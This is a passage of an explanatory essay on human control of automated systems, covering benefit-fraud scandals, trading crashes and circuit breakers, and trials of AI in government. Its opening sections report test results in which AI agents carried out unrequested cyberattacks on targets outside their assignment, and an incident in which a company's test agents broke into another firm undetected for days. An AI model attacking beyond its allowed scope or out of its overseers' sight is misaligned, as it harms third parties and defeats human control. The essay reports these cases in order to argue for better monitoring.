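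In September 2026, according to The Next Web, AISI reported on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because these tests were simulations without the models' usual safeguards, they can't show how often criminals succeed against a defended network. They suggest that defenders may have to watch their own AI agents as well as outsiders.

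Records of real attacks have changed less. Business Report says the average time to develop a working exploit, a way to attack through a particular flaw, has fallen from 72 hours to 24. Yet the number of flaws attackers are known to use hasn't risen along with the number discovered, and *SoK* found no noticeable drop in the time between a flaw's disclosure and its appearance in CISA's catalogue. These findings are compatible because criminals who can write an exploit in a day may still need longer to choose victims and break in. CISA also lists a flaw only once it has reliable evidence of an attack, so its catalogue could miss careful attackers altogether.

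### The breach of Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and then moved to contain them, according to its August technical report.

OpenAI owned the agents and had the authority to stop them, but its sensing failed, and for nine days after the attack began it didn't know it had anything to stop. An off switch gives people control only if they find out in time that they should press it. Here the victim announced the break-in four days before OpenAI recognised its own part in it.

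Requiring a person to approve unusual actions would not have been enough if nobody could see the agents taking them. A company that tests agents needs a record of what they do outside the test, and somebody other than the agents has to check it during the test. The incident shows that a leading AI company can fail to notice promptly when its own systems attack someone else, though one incident can't show how often this happens.

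### Absolute and relative control

Defenders can gain control, by protecting their systems more reliably than before, without gaining on attackers. Suppose a company installs a fix 30 days after a flaw becomes public, and attackers start using the flaw after 3 days. The company is exposed for 27 days. If AI makes both sides three times faster, the company takes 10 days and the attackers take 1. The company still takes ten times as long as the attackers, but it is exposed for only 9 days. If AI speeds up only the attackers, the company is exposed for 29 days.

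Large software makers have probably gained in absolute terms. They find many more flaws than before and still repair them on time, and attackers' known use of flaws hasn't risen in proportion. But these records don't measure how many break-ins the repairs prevented, and nobody has shown that defenders have gained relative to attackers. AISI's tests give some reason to expect attackers to gain on defenders if access to capable models spreads faster than patches.

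Volunteers with a growing pile of unread reports may not have gained control in either sense, and the same is true of a water company that can't patch its pumps. They depend on the same programs as the large companies but can't repair them as fast. For them, a flaw that AI has found and published but nobody has fixed is worse than an undiscovered one, unless attackers would soon have found it anyway.

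## Official inquiries into automated public decisions and markets

Technology companies choose what to reveal about their failures. Parliaments, royal commissions and regulators can demand documents and question witnesses, so they can often establish who knew about a fault and who had the power to stop it. Their inquiries show that stopping a harmful program in benefit systems depended on staff, managers and judges, while in financial markets much of the stopping is automatic.

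### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share, and stopped their benefits without giving reasons, according to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020). DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused.

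The authority chose some of these parents with a machine-learning model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate, using nationality as one factor. Staff reviewed high-scoring applications by hand and had the time and authority to disagree with the model, but they lacked the information to do so because they didn't learn why it had picked those applications.

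The law determined how much a parent had to repay, and the model had no influence on the amount. The authority read the law as all or nothing. A parent who received €10,000 in benefits and paid only €1,800 of the €2,000 she owed towards the childcare could have to repay the full €10,000. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. Under a proportionate rule, a parent whom the model wrongly flagged would have faced an unpleasant check but not financial ruin.

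One mother, Gerda, had to repay €1,500 a month, which was more than she earned. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reports that fines raised her debt from €30,000 to €170,000, and that her two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though this figure doesn't show how many would have gone into care anyway.

Many people could have stopped the wrongful treatment of parents accused of childcare fraud. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority, Sandra Palmen, advised that it had acted wrongly in one group of cases, and managers set her advice aside. DutchNews' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) reports that a parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives'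 *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to People and Law"), begins its conclusions with wrong choices in making and applying the law. Danaher worried that under algocracy citizens couldn't contest an algorithm's reasoning, but these parents couldn't contest the officials' reasoning either.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used no machine learning. The government began it in 2015 to recover welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. People on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office holds annual totals. The program compared the two by assuming that people earned the same amount all year:

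assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A student works from July to December for $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. From January to June she earns nothing and correctly claims $500 in each of 13 fortnights. The program spreads her annual income of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, which gives $1,000 a fortnight and would have entitled her to only $100. It calculates a debt of 13 × $400 = $5,200, although she owes nothing.

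Somebody who did earn $1,000 every fortnight and concealed it would have the same annual total and really would owe $5,200. That total doesn't contain enough information for any program, however advanced, to tell the two cases apart. As The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out, the method was especially bad for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

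Before Robodebt, staff asked employers for payslips when the figures didn't match. Robodebt left recipients to find this evidence, and often used the average if they didn't supply any. Some recipients couldn't answer the letters because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

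An Australian Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice*, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

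Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) recounts that the scheme was facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts from averages alone until November 2019. An appeals tribunal ruled against averaging many times in those years, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt, and the department carried on with everyone else's. A Federal Court case finally ended the practice. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced the debts based on averaging to zero.

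An official with a calculator could have made the same mistake, but the software made it possible to repeat it hundreds of thousands of times. The official might also have noticed that the answers made no sense. People decided to use averages, shift the burden of proof and ignore the tribunal. The Dutch model contributed somewhat more to the harm, because its output helped determine who the victims were.

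### The missing comparison with manual administration

These inquiries provide strong evidence of who knew what. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents from the government, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). But the commission had a political origin, since the new government had promised it during an election campaign and it investigated the previous government's scheme. In the Netherlands, members of parliament were partly investigating their own institution. Both inquiries published enough evidence for others to check their conclusions.

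Neither inquiry could show whether automation makes public administration worse on average. Governments hold such inquiries only into programs that have gone wrong, and nobody estimated how many people officials would have wrongly accused without the software. Staff working by hand might have ruined as many families if they had applied the Dutch all-or-nothing rule to the same number. Estimating the software's effect would require comparing offices that differ only in whether they use it.

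### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam came closer to such a test because it tried out a fraud model before adopting it. The model, Smart Check, helped staff decide which welfare applications to investigate, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*. A wrong flag therefore meant an unnecessary investigation, far less serious than an automatic debt. The city knew about the childcare scandal and spent much time and money following the recommended practices for fair AI.

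The model was biased when the city first tested it, so the developers revised it. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary of the story, some biases remained in a pilot on real applications, including one against women. The city dropped the model in 2023. MIT Technology Review (2025), which investigated the project with Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw*, reports that the pilot showed the model was neither fair nor effective.

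According to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post by a keynote speaker and so a weaker source, the earlier version of the model had unfairly targeted migrants and men, and the developers' main remedy was reweighting. Reweighting makes some past cases count for more when the model learns.

A correction like this can shift errors from one group to another without reducing the total. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest men and 60 of 1,000 honest women. Developers adjust it until it wrongly flags 80 of each group on old data. Among the same number of honest new applicants, it wrongly flags 60 men and 100 women. The bias now runs against women, and 160 honest people still face an investigation.

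Old records can also hide errors, because a city learns the truth only about the applicants it investigated. A pilot on new applications is therefore a better test. Amsterdam could also easily stop using the model, since its staff were still doing the work without it. The decision to stop doesn't show that those staff were fair. They may have biases that are harder to measure than a program's.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

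Benefit errors accumulated for years, but on 6 May 2010 US markets fell and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The disruption centred on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The S&P 500 was already down 4.35% by 2:40 p.m. in New York, according to a presentation by the US market regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010).

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote the regulators' later account, which supplies most of this timeline:

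- **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute the program aims to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.
- **2:44 p.m.** Price quotes from the New York Stock Exchange start to lag in 1,665 securities, by 5 to 20 seconds or more, according to ForexLive's *CFTC-SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010).
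- **2:45:28 p.m.** The program has sold about 35,000 contracts. Offers to buy have shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning. The Chicago exchange's computers halt E-mini trading.
- **2:45:33 p.m.** Trading resumes after five seconds, and the E-mini stabilises and then recovers.
- **By 3:00 p.m.** Traders have made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some are for a penny or $100,000, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports.
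- **3:08 p.m.** The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop.

The selling program followed a simple rule based on trading volume, which was a bad measure of demand. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth, so frantic trading made the program sell faster even though there were no more real buyers than before. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, far too few to absorb the program's 75,000. The fast traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell.

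The exchange's computers started the five-second pause automatically, so nobody there had to recognise a crash. Many investors leave stop orders, which tell a broker to sell if the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can trigger the next. The computers paused trading if a chain of these orders would otherwise move the E-mini by more than six index points, or roughly half a percent. During the pause, people and programs could place or cancel orders, but no trades took place. An auction then set a new starting price.

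CME Group, which runs the exchange, noted that the E-mini stopped falling at the pause while shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling. CME had an interest in making this point, but the regulators' timeline shows the same sequence. The comparison suggests that the pause helped, though other problems, such as the delayed quotes, also affected share prices.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

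*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US stock market regulator, the SEC, explains an error inside one firm, Knight Capital, on 1 August 2012. The firm handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, but didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 a technician installing new software missed one of eight servers, and nobody checked his work. The new software reused a signal that had once switched on Power Peg.

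Between about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning a Power Peg error. Nobody acted on them, since staff didn't generally read that type of message. When the market opened, the eighth server began sending orders without ever registering that it had finished. Senior staff soon saw large positions building up, but their monitoring screen lagged, didn't show the limits and gave no alerts.

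Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so engineers looked for the cause while the system kept trading. They guessed that the new software was to blame and removed it from the seven healthy servers, which then started to run Power Peg too. By the time Knight stopped the orders, at around 10:15, it had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second. Knight lost over $460 million on those trades.

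The account that collected these unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any system that could stop trading. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning. At the average pace of $148 million a minute, an automatic $2 million limit would have stopped the program in about one second.

Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, but those findings rest on detailed electronic records. The engineers' failed repair is good evidence for having a limit that works even when engineers misdiagnose the problem.

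### Halts, price bands and limits

US regulators and exchanges have since strengthened three kinds of automatic control.

Pre-trade limits apply to a single firm. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders that exceed a set capital limit before they reach the market. Brokers had to comply with parts of the rule from July 2011 and the rest from the end of November 2011, so all of it was in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and found them adequate, but didn't consider what would happen if the order program malfunctioned.

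Price bands apply to individual shares. In June 2010 regulators introduced a five-minute pause for shares that moved 10% within five minutes, but a single mistaken trade could trigger it. From April 2013 exchanges phased in bands that prevent such trades, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*. If a share has averaged $50 over the previous five minutes and its band is 5%, nobody can trade it below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

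Market-wide halts had existed since 1988, but the 2010 Flash Crash didn't trigger one because the Dow Jones index fell 9.16% and a halt required 10%. Since February 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Under these rules, the S&P 500's 8.58% fall in the Flash Crash would have triggered the first halt.

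The first circuit-breaker threshold halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, including one second after the opening on 16 March. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchanges and trading firms assessed the rules, which the exchanges had written, and concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm.

Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) reports critics' fear that investors will rush to sell before a halt locks them in. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* gives the critics some support, finding that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed in 2020. But it also found that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest, and concluded that, overall, the halts helped to stabilise the market.

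A trading halt doesn't prevent a justified fall in prices. The S&P 500 still ended 16 March down 12%. Halts widen human control if the goal is to give buyers and sellers time to respond, but they don't let regulators control what shares are worth.

### AI trading and correlated behaviour

The Flash Crash and Knight's failure both came from simple programs. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that more advanced AI could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act the same way under stress, amplifying shocks.

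Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling on a bad day, and the market can absorb sales by 30. If the funds decide independently, about 10 will sell, and almost never more than 30. If they all follow the same model, all 100 will sell together on about one bad day in ten, and none will sell on the others. The average is still 10 funds per bad day, so each fund's own risk report looks the same in both cases.

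The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that firms hadn't yet adopted advanced AI in ways that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to grow, potentially rapidly. In April the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened. It said it was running simulations and studying with other countries how AI agents might affect trading, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) adds that one focus of the tests is "herding". Simulations can show how a herd might form, but their results depend on how closely the simulated agents resemble real ones.

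The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 non-binding practices for firms, covering governance and the stages of developing and using AI, and the FSB has since finalised them. Good governance inside each firm would do little about the 100 funds, because only a regulator with data from all of them could see that they are using the same model.

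In August the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that frontier AI was among the most pressing emerging risks, according to InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (2026). The article also reports regulators' concerns about stretched share valuations and cyber attacks, so it isn't evidence that AI trading has already destabilised markets. Existing trading halts would interrupt a sudden wave of identical sales, but if every model started selling again when trading resumed, the halt would only have delayed the fall in prices.

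### Why benefit systems had no equivalent pause

A trading halt needs no human judgement in the moment because people made the difficult decisions beforehand. They chose a measure that computers update constantly, a threshold, and a response that does little harm if unnecessary, since most investors can wait 15 minutes.

The Dutch and Australian systems relied on the people affected to notice and contest each error. Parents had to challenge decisions without knowing the reasons for them. Australians had to find old payslips, and when they won at the tribunal, nothing changed for others. A legal right to human review likewise only helps people who have the time, evidence and confidence to use it. The Dutch authority also chose the wrong default when it stopped parents' money first and left them to prove their innocence. A family can lose its home if a benefit is paused, whereas pausing a debt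 delays repayment to the state.

A government could build something closer to a trading halt. Each month staff could check 200 randomly chosen debts against payslips, and all debt collection would stop automatically if more than 10 were wrong. If 2% of debts were wrong, staff would find about 4 errors, and collection would almost always continue. If 30% were wrong, they would find about 60, and collection would stop within a month instead of years. A random sample is better than counting successful appeals, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and the most vulnerable may never do so. Staff would again have to collect payslips for 200 people a month, work that Robodebt had shifted to the people accused of owing money.

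## Trials of AI as an aid to governing

Unlike inquiries into failures, trials can show whether AI helps a government. But most trials so far have tested only one part of the control loop, such as predicting a storm or sorting letters from the public, and few have followed the result through to a decision.

### Weather and flood forecasts

The clearest gains are in prediction. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, put an AI model called AIFS into regular service in February 2025. AIFS learned from past records how the weather changes from one moment to the next, and it forecasts 15 days ahead by using each prediction as the starting point for another. It runs alongside the centre's older model, which calculates the physics of the atmosphere. ECMWF (2025) reports that AIFS beats leading physics-based models by up to 20% on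 many measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

"Up to 20%" describes the best results, not the average. Lang and Magnusson point out in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the first AI weather models also tended to smooth away small features. Suppose a storm is equally likely to drop 100 millimetres of rain on the reservoir operator's valley or on the next one. A model trained to minimise average squared error will predict 50 millimetres for both, though her valley will get either 100 or none.

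In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts. If the operator sees 100 millimetres falling on her valley in about half of them, she knows there is an even chance of a flood and can start lowering the lake. ECMWF says this version improves on physics-based models by up to 20% on some measures, but at a lower resolution. Chantry (2025) reports in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* that adding physical limits to the single-forecast version substantially improved its predictions of rain and snow.

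Flood forecasting has made similar progress. In *Global Prediction of Extreme Floods in Ungauged Watersheds* (2024), Grey Nearing and colleagues at Google tested an AI model on rivers without gauges. Its forecasts of extreme floods five days ahead were about as reliable as a leading older system's estimates for the same day. They tested it on past floods, and Google has an interest in the result. But five extra days of warning would be a large gain for a country that can't afford gauges.

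The public authorities that use these forecasts gain control, but some depend more than others on the provider. ECMWF belongs to its member states and has made AIFS open, so a national weather service can run the model itself. An authority that relies on Google's forecasts depends on the company to keep providing them.

### From a forecast to a decision

A forecast gives people control only if somebody acts on it in time. On 29 October 2024, Spain's weather agency issued its highest warning for the Valencia region at about 7:30 a.m. The regional government didn't send a phone alert until 8:11 p.m., when water was already running through many towns. More than 220 people died. A more accurate forecast would have done little to shorten that delay.

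There is better evidence that forecasts change what farmers do. Fiona Burlig and colleagues, in *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation* (2024), randomly chose which of 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana would receive a forecast of when the monsoon would arrive. Farmers who learned that it would come later than they expected planted less land, while those who learned that it would come earlier spent more on their crops. The forecast didn't come from a modern AI model, but the trial shows that people will act on a prediction they can use.

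In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent monsoon forecasts based partly on AIFS to about 38 million farmers. Finding out whether the forecasts improved their harvests would require a comparison like the one in Telangana. The farmers gained control in this case, because each decided what to plant.

ECMWF also notes in its newsletter that machine-learning forecasts are less "jumpy", an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure. The forecasts change less from one run to the next, which matters because people may ignore an evacuation order if officials have just cancelled an earlier one.

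### The Habermas Machine

Forecasts help people reach goals they have already chosen. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, tried using AI to help people choose them. It built a system that drafts statements a divided group can agree on, and named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that reasonable people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested this "Habermas Machine" on 5,734 people in the UK, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. It works as follows:

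1. Each member of a small group, usually of five, privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system counts these predicted rankings as votes of equal weight.
4. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new drafts, and members rank those.

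The researchers compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and randomly choosing one member of each to mediate. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and could earn a bonus, but they weren't professionals, and participants couldn't criticise the mediators' drafts. The AI's statements were also longer on average, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

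Groups that used the system became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a group split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, which is equivalent to one person changing sides in one of every five groups. It didn't rise among people who only read each other's opinions. However, in an exploratory analysis, agreement shifted by similar amounts when the human mediator's statement won, so the improvement may come from mediation in general. The system's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

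The AI's statements took account of minority opinions. The minority made up an average of 29% of divided groups, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Participants' own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no experts, the system doesn't check facts, and no authority had to act on the statements. The trial is good evidence that AI can help small groups agree on a text, but not that they would choose better policies or that a government would carry them out.

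### Whether AI mediation can scale

A country can't deliberate in groups of five. A follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, acknowledges that when a system builds a statement from 1,000 opinions, nobody can easily check whether the statement is faithful to them or whether the system invented some of them. The statement might also win wide approval because it has little content.

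They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in groups of ten, and then combine the ten results into one. This would produce 111 statements, but each participant would need to check only three. Minority views could be lost as the statements are combined. If 100 of the 1,000 people share an objection and sit one to a table, each table may treat it as one person's quirk, and the final statement won't mention it. Nobody has tested whether the extra weight the system gives to minorities would prevent this.

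Participants' time also limits AI-mediated deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which would remove citizens from a process meant to give them a say.

Others object to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the scholar Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and Palomo Hernández argues that the choice of training data and voting method builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) adds that participants never deal with each other directly. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. This is a good answer to the first objection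 but not the second, because participants gained some control over the wording of a statement, while the organisers still chose the question and the rule for counting votes.

### Sorting responses to public consultations

Governments ask the public for opinions and often get more responses than they can read. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, and some receive over 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to sort them. Consult reads the responses to a question and proposes a list of themes, such as "cost" or "safety". Officials edit the list, and a language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

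The evaluations score Consult by how well its themes match a reviewer's:

F1 = 2 × shared themes ÷ (Consult's themes + the reviewer's themes)

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports the first live test of Consult, an AI tool that assigns themes to consultation responses. The test used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, and Consult's average score for agreement with the reviewers was 0.76. If Consult assigns themes A and B to a response and the reviewer assigns A, B and C, the score is 2 × 2 ÷ (2 + 3) = 0.8. Consult's ranking of themes by popularity was also close to the reviewers'.

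Consult was much worse at recognising ideas that weren't on the list. Reviewers put 793 responses under "Other", while Consult put only 47 there. Some of the 793 were reviewers' mistakes, and an earlier, longer list had covered most of the missing themes. But a consultation is partly meant to find points officials haven't thought of, and a tool that files those points under familiar headings hides them.

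The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger evaluation, of a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. Reviewers left 73% of Consult's results unchanged, while two reviewers agreed exactly on only 65%. The Incubator concluded that Consult was at least as consistent as people. It also found no difference in Consult's performance between respondents with and without disabilities.

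That conclusion is too generous, because reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. Suppose two reviewers each independently change 27% of its answers. Each agrees with Consult 73% of the time, but both keep its answer only 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they often make the same change, each will therefore agree with Consult more than with the other. The test would produce this pattern even if Consult's answers were mediocre. Reviewers also spent a median of 19 seconds per response, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people in a hurry will accept a plausible suggestion. A fairer test would have reviewers sort some responses without seeing Consult's answers.

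*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release about a review of the water industry, makes a similar mistake. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Agreeing with either of two groups is easier than agreeing with one. A third group of people that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, independently, would agree with at least one of them about 80% of the time. The press release also gives a more reasonable comparison, with F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.82 for Consult and 0.74 between the groups.

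The savings are more convincing. Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. If 22 hours was their total working time, they had about 1.6 seconds per response and can't have read most of them. The team did read the responses from organisations with a stake in the industry. In May 2025 the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response.

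### Whether the responses had any influence

Sorting responses accurately helps the public only if officials are willing to change their plans. The benefits consultation received 47,983 replies, but only 14,763 answered the department's own questions, according to *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics*, a page on the claimants' advice site Benefits and Work. Most of the others used surveys by outside organisations, because the department hadn't asked about some of the most important changes. NIHRC (2025), Northern Ireland's human rights commission, also complained that the department was going ahead with major changes to disability benefits without consulting anyone about them.

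The government withdrew its most disputed change, a stricter test for a disability benefit, on 1 July 2025, after members of its own party threatened to vote against the bill. This was one day after the consultation closed and eight weeks before the Incubator published its evaluation. Claimants and their supporters got part of what they wanted through Parliament, without Consult playing any role.

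Consult has therefore mainly given more control to officials, who get a summary sooner and have more time to think about it. The government built the tool itself and published the code, so it depends less on an outside supplier than most buyers of AI do. Citizens gain if officials use the time to consider their responses, as English law already requires. The Consultation Institute, which advises on consultations, describes the legal test as whether decision-makers conscientiously took the responses into account, and an F1 score doesn't measure that.

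### Simulated populations

A government could also test a policy on simulated people before asking real ones. Researchers give a language model a description of a person, or an interview transcript, and have it answer questions as that person would. By repeating this for a thousand people, they can survey a simulated population about a new tax within an afternoon.

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 Americans using two-hour interviews with each of them. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would have matched 68%.

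Later tests were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng and colleagues compared people with simulated copies of themselves in 19 studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and the copy's was about 0.2, so the copies accounted for about 4% of the differences between people. The copies' answers varied less than people's answers did, and were more accurate for people who were educated, well paid and politically moderate.

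Simulated people who vary too little can mislead a government even if their average is right. Suppose the most that households would pay for flood protection is spread evenly from £0 to £100 a year, while for their simulated copies it ranges only from £40 to £60. The average is £50 in both cases. If the water authority charges £30, the simulation predicts that nobody will object, but 30% of real households will think it too much. The simulation misses the people most likely to resist the policy or suffer from it.

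Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg question whether most simulations have been properly tested. Their review of the field, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), found that many researchers had judged their simulations by whether the behaviour looked believable. A simulation may still help officials find confusing wording or an obvious loophole before they publish a proposal. But it gives the people it imitates no control, since they can't correct what their copies say and may never know the copies exist.

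### Whether optimisation suits societies

Some researchers think governments are wrong to treat such problems as ones of optimisation. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, who include the Swiss-based complexity researcher Dirk Helbing, argue that automation works well in production and logistics but less well in social systems, where people's own choices matter. They give several reasons:

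- No science can say what a society should optimise, and any single measure grossly oversimplifies what people want.
- A government that relies on data tends to neglect what it can't easily measure, such as trust, freedom and friendship.
- Deliberation produces new solutions, and top-down control suppresses them.
- Our ability to transmit and process data hasn't kept up with the complexity of networked societies, a problem that Chile's planners had already met with Cybersyn.

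*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that AI can't offer an escape from politics in social policy, because people have to settle what counts as success before the software can start. It contrasts this with predicting when a machine will break down. Everybody wants the machine to keep running, so engineers can optimise without a political argument.

The trials mostly support this. Forecasting works because nearly everyone agrees that a forecast should match the weather. Consult's trouble with unlisted themes fits the claim that systems designed from above miss new ideas, and simulations of people are least accurate for those who differ most from the average. The Dutch and Australian benefit systems had the measurable target of recovering money, which left out what mattered to the families.

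But the line between production and society is less sharp than Pournaras and colleagues suggest. Tessler and colleagues' 2026 paper describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old algorithm weighed waiting time and the years of life a patient could expect to gain, and critics thought it unfair to older people. After many rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and other experts arrived at a formula with ten factors. An algorithm still ranks the patients, but the people affected helped choose what it optimises. This example of optimisation in a social system won wide praise, though it took 20 years.

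Pournaras and colleagues would probably welcome this example, since they want AI to support public participation. They object most strongly to a system that both chooses the goal and enforces it. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that controls a city's traffic lights, road charges and routes, and treats residents as "mobility units" to move efficiently. Even if traffic flowed faster, a resident who preferred a quiet street could not tell the system that it was pursuing the wrong goal. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues, as Danaher does in his critique of algocracy, that people need a way to challenge even a correct decision.

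Neither the critics nor the developers of AI have compared whole systems of government with and without it, but a smaller trial is possible. Researchers could take 40 towns that plan to rebuild their flood defences and randomly choose 20 to use AI to forecast floods, sort residents' comments and draft proposals, while the other 20 work as before. Three years later, the researchers could compare how many homes had flooded, how much each town had spent, and how many residents thought the council had built what they asked for.

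## Rules that require human control

Lawmakers rarely wait for trials like that before requiring human control. Their rules differ in who must act, when, with what information, and with what power to stop a machine or reverse its decision. A rule can be strict on one of these points and omit another, so a person may have full authority to overrule a machine but no time to do it.

### Judgment over the use of force

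No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Countries have discussed such a treaty for over a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a rule.

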